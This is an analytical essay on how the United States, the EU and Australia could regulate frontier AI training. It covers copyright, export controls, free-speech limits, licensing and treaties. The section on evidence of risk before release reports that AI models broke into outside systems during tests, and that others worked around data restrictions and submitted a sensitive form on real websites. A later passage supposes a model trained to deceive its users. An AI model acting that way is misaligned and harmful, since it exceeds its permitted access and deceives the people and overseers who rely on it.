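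Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026. It required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to destroy or retrain any model.

Fair use depends partly on what happens after training. A company that uses its model only internally can argue that it sells nothing in competition with the books, although its purpose is still commercial. The university has a better argument because its purpose is research. It also has a specific exception in the EU, where a 2019 directive lets research organisations copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine text and data for scientific research, even if the owner objects. Anyone else may copy such works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right.

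Corrs explains that developers in Australia will generally need permission because the government has refused to introduce a similar exception. Mansour and colleagues point out that the government has not settled whether its planned rules would cover already-trained models. Whether a country's copyright law applies also usually depends on where the copying happens. In 2025, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its British claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

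### Lawful data and dangerous models

Data protection law protects the people in the data, and copyright law protects the owners of the works. Neither applies according to whether a model is dangerous. A developer could train a model on licensed chemistry textbooks and computer code, remove every name, and comply with both laws even if the model could give expert help with making poisons. Training a small model to write love songs in the style of a living singer could break both.

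Copyright is particularly badly suited to controlling dangerous knowledge because it protects how an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself. The owner's permission also removes the legal problem entirely. If a publisher of virology journals licensed its archive to the seller, training on it would be lawful, even though it could make the model more dangerous.

These laws can still help a safety regulator indirectly. They give developers a reason to keep records of their data, and a lawsuit can make those records public. Judge Alsup's ruling describes in detail how Anthropic built its library, information that no AI safety law had required the company to reveal.

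### Where the controls fail

A control on buying chips does not restrict the use of chips a company already owns. A company with 50,000 suitable chips can use them for one frontier run after another, so delays in closing gaps have lasting effects. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that companies with Chinese parents need licences for advanced chips wherever the companies are located, but Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap may already have let some of them buy chips without one. Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. Smuggling also adds to the stock of chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

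Better training methods also weaken any fixed limit on hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years' time with an eighth of the computation. The 760 H100s that would have needed more than ten years could then train it in about sixteen months. The estimate is uncertain. A limit might still keep a rival behind the frontier, because better methods also help the developers with the most chips, but it would not keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach for long.

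Developers can also split a run between sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect, an American company, trained its INTELLECT-1 model on machines spread over three continents. That run used roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth as many as the four developers' runs, and slow connections make it hard to split frontier runs this way. If the technique improves, each government may see only a modest cluster in its own country. The American rule's method of adding linked data centres together would help only if someone told the Bureau about the links. Volunteers using home computers would be even harder to detect, because those machines don't need planning permission or a special grid connection.

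The most serious weakness may be that a developer can build on an existing model. It can download one whose weights are public and fine-tune it, which takes far fewer chips than the original training run. No export control can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company could do this without importing a chip, so controls on chips would not stop it. The Bureau's identity rule might have made it slightly harder if the rule had covered access to models, but the Bureau wrote it for customers who rent computing power.

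## Free speech and freedom of research as limits on training rules

A law on training can be within a legislature's power and still be invalid because it infringes someone's rights. That risk depends on what the law restricts. Running a computation is much like running a factory, which governments routinely regulate. Publishing a training method is ordinary scientific speech, which courts protect strongly. Releasing a model's weights and supplying its answers fall between the two, and courts have only begun to decide how to treat them.

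### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from making laws that abridge freedom of speech. In the 1990s courts had to apply it to software because the government was restricting exports of encryption programs.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the text of a program as people write and read it, to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had unlimited discretion, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and no court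 could review a refusal. The third judge thought that encryption code was more like a tool than speech, since most people who want it never read it.

*Bernstein* is no longer a precedent. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available source code before the rehearing could take place. A judge dismissed the rest of the suit in 2003.

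In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing such code, but told him the electronic version might need a licence. The court held that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that the government has to show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

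Both professors' cases concerned publishing code, not running it. The *Bernstein* majority contrasted a licence to publish with a building permit, which a newspaper may need for a new printing plant but which gives officials few chances to censor the paper. A licence to start a training run is closer to the building permit because it concerns a large industrial operation rather than what anyone wants to say.

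A developer could reply by citing *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. A licence that applied only to frontier developers would also single out a few companies whose models produce text. The comparison has some force, but Minnesota's only reason for the tax was to raise money, which it could have done by taxing businesses generally. A government that licensed training would be responding to a danger particular to these models.

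### The hydrogen bomb article

Judges are most hostile to a prior restraint, an order or rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices in the majority wrote that the government would have to prove publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

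One federal judge has found that test met. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government sought to stop it under the secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted the injunction because of this "disparity of risk".

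After several newspapers published letters that revealed the same information, the government dropped the case and an appeals court vacated the injunction, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The magazine printed the article that November.

Warren's reasoning is a weak precedent for a government that wants to keep a training method secret. No higher court endorsed it. He also relied on a statute that dealt specifically with data on nuclear weapons, and nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. A more efficient way to train models would help a hospital as much as a terrorist, and its dangers would be much harder to prove.

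### Algorithms, weights and answers

Mark and Scher apply these cases to frontier AI. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, because nobody communicates by reading trillions of numbers. They compare weights to object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer executes, and report that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*.

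It is a mistake to read *Bernstein* as ruling that model weights fall outside the First Amendment. The judges expressed "no opinion" on object code because Snuffle didn't involve any, so that view of weights rests on an analogy. The analogy is reasonable, but a music file is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment protects the song it contains. The best reply is probably that the file records something a person composed, which isn't true of the answers a model will give in the future.

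It therefore matters whether those answers are speech at all, and scholars disagree. Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Eugene Volokh stresses the rights of listeners and points out that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to the words of foreign propagandists and dead people. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which a model has no rights of its own but its text counts as the speech of the person who used it.

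The leading ruling so far, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, is about a chatbot company's liability. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother sue over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

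Developers will have little basis for a First Amendment challenge to rules on training unless courts decide that a model's answers are speech. In that case, rules on fine-tuning will be more open to challenge than rules on computation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social network's choice of which posts to show as a form of expression. A developer makes comparable choices when it fine-tunes a model to be polite, or to decline to take sides on abortion. A law requiring developers to train particular opinions into a model would very probably fail. However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in *Moody* whether choices that a company leaves to an AI tool deserve the same protection.

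### Licences and secrets

Mark and Scher assume that courts might protect models as speech. To survive in that case, they argue, a licensing law should set clear standards for approval and refusal, require prompt decisions, let the developer go to court, and make the government justify any refusal. These safeguards come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship, and the encryption rules in *Bernstein* lacked most of them. A licensing system with all four would have a good chance of surviving. Courts have often upheld controls on software because of what it does, and in 2008 a judge refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor.

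The tests that a model must pass would be harder to defend, because many of them concern what the model writes. If regulators refused a licence because a model gave instructions for making a pathogen, a court might apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could succeed, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach designated terrorist groups even how to resolve disputes peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was near.

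*Holder* is less helpful than they suggest. The Supreme Court stressed that the ban covered only help given in coordination with a terrorist group, and that people could still write whatever they liked independently. The volunteers would publish their weights for everyone, so they look more like independent authors. *Holder* would be more useful against a developer that trained a model for a terrorist group.

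Mark and Scher are much more doubtful about a law that classified AI research as secret. The government would need to meet the Pentagon Papers standard to stop each publication, and they find no clear precedent for doing so because of speculative risks, even existential ones. Models have since caused real security incidents, such as the Medicare breach in Australia, but a break-in at one website falls far short of the irreparable damage to the nation that the standard requires.

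### Reports that a developer must write

A duty to report a training run forces a company to speak, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as restrictions on speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that American courts apply to such laws. The default is strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. For commercial speech (broadly, speech connected with selling something), the government needs only a substantial interest and a rule that directly advances it without demanding more than necessary. The most lenient test covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, but courts disagree about when it applies.

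The first major case on AI concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI asked for an injunction against the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused it on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once the court had more evidence. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision on xAI's appeal by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

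Bernal's reasoning gives less support to requiring reports on a model that has no customers. AB 2013 itself covers only systems "publicly available to Californians for use" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026), so a developer that uses its model only internally doesn't have to publish anything under it.

A ruling about climate change may matter more for frontier developers. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court held that two other duties probably violated the First Amendment: reporting the emissions of suppliers and customers, and publishing a report on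 climate-related financial risks. The judges objected to the risk report because it required predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

By analogy, California could safely ask a developer how many operations a training run used, because that is a fact about the developer's own work. SB 53's requirement to publish a framework for catastrophic risk is more open to legal challenge because it concerns events that have never happened. California could answer that each developer chooses its own approach, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason than informing investors. These are good arguments, but a developer challenging this part of SB 53 in the Ninth Circuit would have a serious case. The Ninth Circuit's view would not bind judges in New York or Illinois.

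Keeping the reports confidential might not solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess the risks their products posed to children, even though they had to show the assessments only to the state. A safer approach is to make the report a small part of a law about conduct. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rules on how apps may deactivate workers' accounts. The rules also required companies to tell workers the standards, but the court treated any burden on speech as incidental. The same reasoning could support a requirement to notify a regulator as part of a licensing system for training.

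### The EU's Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Article 13 says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", and Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a law may limit a Charter right if it respects the essence of the right and is proportionate. To be proportionate, the limit must be suitable for achieving a genuine public aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

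Courts rarely strike down a law for infringing the freedom to conduct a business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches let other channels show short extracts for almost no payment. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), however, it ruled against an order that would have made an internet provider monitor all its customers' traffic indefinitely at its own expense. A licensing requirement for training would therefore be vulnerable to this kind of challenge only if the licence was extremely costly or could be delayed without limit.

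There are few rulings on Article 13. The main one is *Commission v Hungary* (2020), which concerned a law that forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching out of Budapest. The Court found that Hungary had violated academic freedom and the freedom to conduct a business. The imagined university could cite the case against a ban on its research, but in that case Hungary had failed to show that its rules served a real public need. EU law already requires scientists to get permission for animal experiments, so requiring prior permission for research is not in itself disproportionate.

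The EU's courts are also more willing than American ones to accept uncertain evidence of harm. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that it endangered people. They required only that the risk not be purely hypothetical. EU legislators could similarly act on test results suggesting that a model might help someone make a weapon, without waiting for an attack.

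A member state that regulated training outside the scope of EU law would have to respect its own constitution instead. Germany's constitution protects research in strong terms, but in 2010 the German Constitutional Court upheld a public register of fields with genetically modified crops, even though vandals could use it to find and destroy experiments. A confidential register of training runs would be much easier to justify.

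European governments have also occasionally tried to control scientific publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published a paper on making bird flu spread between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court later ruled that the government could require the licence, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether it could.

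### Australia's implied freedom

Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, to research or to run a business. The High Court has inferred a narrower freedom of political communication from the sections that require parliament to be chosen by voters, since voters can't choose properly without information. This freedom limits what legislatures may do but doesn't give anyone a personal right.

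The Court asks whether a law burdens communication about politics or government. If it does, the law must have a legitimate purpose and pursue it by proportionate means. In *Brown v Tasmania* (2017), the Court struck down parts of a law that let police remove protesters from forestry sites. But in October 2025 it unanimously upheld the government's power to refuse a visa to Candace Owens, an American commentator who had planned a speaking tour. Since the Court allowed the government to keep a political speaker out of the country, a challenge to a rule about data centres has little chance of succeeding.

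A training run isn't political communication, even if people later ask the model about an election. Australia's implied freedom of political communication would matter more if Parliament forbade a developer's employees to warn the public about a model. If the government took a company's model weights, the company would have a stronger argument under section 51(xxxi) of the Constitution, which requires Parliament to provide just terms when it acquires property. The company could not easily use that section against a rule that only stopped it from training. In 2012 the High Court rejected tobacco companies' claim that plain packaging laws had acquired their trademarks, because the government had gained no property by restricting how the trademarks were used.

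### A report, a licence and a ban on publishing

Suppose a government is considering three rules. The first requires developers to tell a regulator when they start a training run above 10²⁶ operations, the second requires them to get a licence first, and the third forbids publishing a particular training method.

In the United States, the ban on publishing is by far the most vulnerable to challenge. It would be a prior restraint on scientific speech, and courts would presume it unconstitutional whether the author was a company or a university. The licence would probably survive if it applied to the computation and included the safeguards from *Freedman*, but judging models by their answers would invite strict scrutiny. The reporting duty is the safest, provided that it covers facts and not predictions.

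The ban is also the rule most open to legal challenge in the European Union, because it would limit freedom of expression under Article 11 of the Charter as well as freedom of research. But European judges would apply the same proportionality test to all three rules, so the difference between the ban and the licence would be smaller than in the United States. A ban limited to a method with a proven link to weapons might survive. Judges could reject the licence requirement for the university if they thought a report and a safety test would be enough. The reporting duty should pass easily.

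In Australia, the reporting duty and the licence would hardly affect the implied freedom of political communication. The ban would affect it only if its wording also covered public debate about AI policy, for example by stopping an engineer from explaining why a method was dangerous. Parliament could avoid that with an exception for political discussion. The Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 already makes it a crime to publish certain military technology without approval.

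## Which dangerous development remains unregulated, and why

Governments can require developers to report a large training run without violating constitutional rights, and can probably require a licence to start one. As of December 2026, none of the three systems requires a licence, and only the EU requires some developers to announce a run. The table shows, for each of the four test developers, whether Congress, the Australian Parliament or the EU could regulate the training run ("power") and whether a law now in force regulates it because of the model's dangers ("law"). The American column assumes that the training takes place in California and that both companies earn more than $500 million a year.

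| Developer | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Power: yes. Law: California's SB 53, but no federal law | Power: yes. Law: none | Power: yes. Law: the AI Act, from the start of the main run on the Commission's reading |
| The internal user | Power: probably. Law: SB 53, including its rules on internal use | Power: yes. Law: none | Power: probably, as part of a law that also covers models on sale. Law: none for the training, though the AI Act probably applies once staff in the EU use the model |
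| The volunteers | Power: probably. Law: only SB 53's lighter duties | Power: partial, for example if they train over the internet or in a territory. Law: none | Power: probably, if they publish the weights. Law: doubtful, because giving the weights away may not be a commercial activity |
| The university | Power: probably, but the least certain of the four. Law: SB 53 may not apply to public universities | Power: probably. Law: none | Power: uncertain. Law: none, because the AI Act excludes scientific research |

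### Why the gaps exist

Very few of these gaps exist because a national legislature lacks the power to close them. The clearest case is the group of Australian volunteers who train on their own machines in one building. The EU's power over the university is in doubt, and the US Supreme Court could weaken Congress's power over unpaid work. These constitutional problems limit only one level of government, and every training run in the table is within the power of at least one legislature. For example, Victoria's parliament could license the volunteers, and a member state could license the university.

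Most of the gaps are political, meaning that a legislature has the power to regulate but has not used it. This is true of the lack of a US federal law and of every "none" in the Australian column, apart from some of those for volunteers. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most state legislative activity on AI in the US does not regulate how developers build systems.

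In the report that set out its conditions for preemption, Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that no law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The first point describes American law fairly but slightly understates EU law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk, although nobody yet knows how much mitigation a court would demand.

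The AI Act's main weakness is that it applies fully to a developer that plans to sell its model in Europe, but much less clearly to one that hasn't decided yet. Article 114 gave EU legislators a reason to tie the Act closely to the market, but they could probably have covered in-house training too, so this gap is also mainly political.

Regulators also lack information. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Medicare breach. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this. Clearer drafting would reduce that uncertainty. The gap is wider in the United States, where no federal agency has a standing right to be told when a large training run begins, though Congress could create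 such a right.

A law can also fail because the training happens abroad, where inspectors can't enter a data centre without permission and fines may be hard to collect. Solving this problem requires the cooperation of the country where the computers are. Neither a constitutional amendment nor a change of government would solve it.

### Military and intelligence models

The table leaves out developers that many laws deliberately exempt. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. An army that trained a model solely to attack computer networks would therefore have no obligations to the Commission. A system that also has civilian uses remains covered, so a company can't escape the Act just by winning a defence contract.

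The EU lacks the constitutional power to close this gap, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. In the United States and Australia the obstacle is political, because the US Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and Australia's defence power would let its Parliament do the same. American states could not fill the gap. In *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's tax on the national bank, and the same principle would prevent California from requiring a federal agency to get a licence for its own training runs.

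Armed forces sometimes review technology before they develop it. In 2023 the Pentagon reissued a directive requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in the field. This resembles the two-stage permission that nuclear regulators give. However, the directive is an internal policy that a defence secretary can change, and it covers weapons, not general-purpose models.

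The exemption matters more for AI than its usual justification suggests. A military developer may want the best attack code its model can write, whereas a commercial developer wants its model to refuse strangers who ask for such code. Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the government to learn of mistakes. Legislators could keep the work secret and still require an independent official with a security clearance to check how the agency contains its models.

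### The case for regulating only use

Most of these gaps hardly matter if harm occurs only when somebody uses a model. Perault (2025) makes this argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He notes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but doesn't regulate how companies make hammers. Lawmakers similarly didn't regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, but held people responsible for how they used them. Laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to people who use AI, so he would rather train prosecutors than add to developers' paperwork.

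Perault also worries about competition, because Google can pay dozens of lawyers to study a licensing rule and a start-up can't. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, went further. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a word processor, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so making developers liable for misuse would leave only big companies able to build such models.

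Tests during development also have limits. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in Fortune (2026) that nobody can test a model in advance for every task, tool and setting, because some of the tools don't exist yet. He proposed continuous evaluation in the real world instead of a certificate before release. This is a good argument against relying on a single test, but it does not show that a developer should be free to leave a half-trained model unguarded.

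Perault's objection about start-ups depends on the threshold. Few start-ups, and hardly any university laboratories, can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 keeps its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. The objection would be serious if the threshold were much lower. The hammer comparison is weaker. Governments regulate the making of some things before anyone uses them, including explosives and nuclear reactors, when acting only after the first injury would be too late.

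Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that users can do little about some of the worst risks. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, a bank that buys access to it will probably not notice, and may itself be deceived. They also doubt that rules on use are lighter than rules on developers. Under a 2025 Texas bill, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Texas legislators could have drafted a narrower bill, but rules on use tend to cover far more people than rules on a handful of developers.

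### Evidence of risk before release

Models have already acted on the outside world before any customer could use them. The Anthropic models that broke into outside organisations during security tests included one meant for internal research. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Better ordinary security would have prevented the break-ins, but a law that applied only from release would not have required it.

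In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that models had worked around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the conduct as much less severe than the earlier security incidents. Outsiders can't fully check that assessment, because the report leaves out the organisations' names and many details, although a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

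These cases are evidence for duties on security and reporting. A legislator who wanted to ban large training runs would also need evidence that a run is likely to cause a catastrophe, which these cases do not provide.

The other main evidence is about speed. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration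 to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

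Faster progress is not itself a harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, though it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration became much clearer once METR included the company's unreleased models. A regulator that learns about models on their release date will therefore tend to underestimate what developers can do.

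Much of the dispute depends on what counts as use. If "use" includes a company's own staff using a model to design the next one, a law on use could cover the work that METR studied. But Perault has consumers in mind, and a law based on consumer protection would not cover that work. Pistillo notes that the EU's Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, but the Code applies to in-house models only if the AI Act does.

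Some opponents of heavy regulation now accept that frontier models pose risks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls these risks "very much real" and mentions incidents with internally deployed models, but warns that government institutions are badly equipped to evaluate them. On present evidence, requiring developers to secure models, report large training runs and disclose incidents before release seems well justified. The case for a licence is weaker because it depends on regulators being able to tell a dangerous run from a safe one before it starts.

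### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach duties to large developers rather than to particular models. Their illustrative definition of a "covered frontier developer" is any person or organisation that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so this year. They deliberately leave open what the duties would be, which could range from regular reports on new capabilities to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power stations.

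A company-based law would cover risks that are not tied to a particular model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are fairly safe separately, such as a capable agent that knows little biology and a weaker model that knows a lot. Regulators would not have to decide when a heavily modified model had become a new one. Developers that sell their models and those that only use them internally would have the same duties if they spent the same amount.

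The sample wording's trigger would also apply earlier than SB 53's. A laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no revenue isn't a large frontier developer under SB 53, however much it trains, but the sample wording would cover it as soon as it planned to spend the money.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge two weaknesses. The first is that a company could divide $1.2 billion of research between two subsidiaries, each below the limit. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The second, which is harder to answer, is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss the people who have them. Such a law would not cover the volunteers and most universities even at the start.

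The proposal fits Australia's constitution very well if Parliament drops the word "individual" and limits the law to constitutional corporations. In the United States, a billion dollars of spending would be strong evidence of a link to commerce. The EU would still have to explain how the law helped the internal market.

Trump administration officials are considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, according to Lawfare. Developers could appeal first to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers in this way, as an example of a body whose rules keep up with its industry. The danger is that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves, though Lawfare argues that careful design of the organisation's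 governance can reduce this risk. Congress would probably have to pass a statute, since the president can't normally order private companies to join such a body.

### Regulating the run

A duty that begins when anyone starts a large enough training run would cover all four developers, including the two that a spending threshold would miss. It would also give a regulator time to ask questions. A notice takes an afternoon to write, but waiting 30 days for a licence could leave 50,000 chips idle. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost the developer $72 million unless it had other work for the chips.

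The larger problem is deciding which computation to count. Suppose the main run uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations, a failed stretch that engineers had to repeat uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an older model uses 10²⁵ to write practice problems for the new one. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ if everything counts, but 8 × 10²⁵ if only the successful run does. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated work and abandoned branches would let developers hide substantial parts of their work from oversight. Counting everything makes evasion harder but requires more records.

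Even an accurate count of training compute may be a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on large pretraining runs will become less effective as developers find other ways to improve models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold. If AI is also finding more efficient training methods, as METR's results suggest, such a threshold will become outdated sooner.

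Each trigger misses some developers that the other covers, so a legislature could regulate any developer that either spent more than a set amount or started a training run above a set size. The spending trigger would cover a rich company that trained many small models, and the size trigger would cover the university. Neither would cover a group that cheaply fine-tuned somebody else's published weights, so governments would still need laws on weapons and computer crime to deal with such groups.

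### Several powers and matching laws

Neither trigger expands a legislature's powers. But a statute can rest on several powers at once, so that it survives if a court rejects one of them. Australian drafters could rely on the powers over companies, communications and territories, and on any relevant treaty. American drafters could similarly list alternative links to commerce.

This technique makes the law more complex. A developer may have to read several clauses and take legal advice to learn whether the law applies to it, and an opponent can challenge each clause separately. The technique is less useful in the EU, where the Court of Justice accepts two legal bases only if a law's aims are inseparable and the legislative procedures are compatible.

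Matching state laws, modelled on Australia's gene technology scheme, could cover the volunteers without relying on a broad reading of any federal power, but only if every state agrees and adopts later amendments. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have begun to do something similar without a matching federal law. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, expects legal definitions of a frontier model to diverge. For example, the European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. The think tank wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a common definition based on dangerous capabilities.

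Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that states could use the same compute threshold but count computation differently, so that a model was covered in California and not in New York. Shared rules for counting computation would take little effort and remove much of this problem, though they wouldn't help with states that chose not to pass a law.

### Agreements with other countries

Only cooperation between governments can deal with training abroad. A treaty could require each country to license large training runs on its own territory, and could cover military runs if governments agreed. In Australia, it would also fill the gap in federal power over the volunteers. A treaty would be the slowest of these remedies, and a country that refused to join could offer its data centres to developers who wanted to avoid the rules.

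A treaty also needs a way to check that governments comply. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining. Inspectors in data centres might prevent similar cheating, but they would need to learn something about what the computers were doing. Governments would probably guard that information from a rival's inspectors at least as closely as Anthropic guarded the evidence it showed METR.
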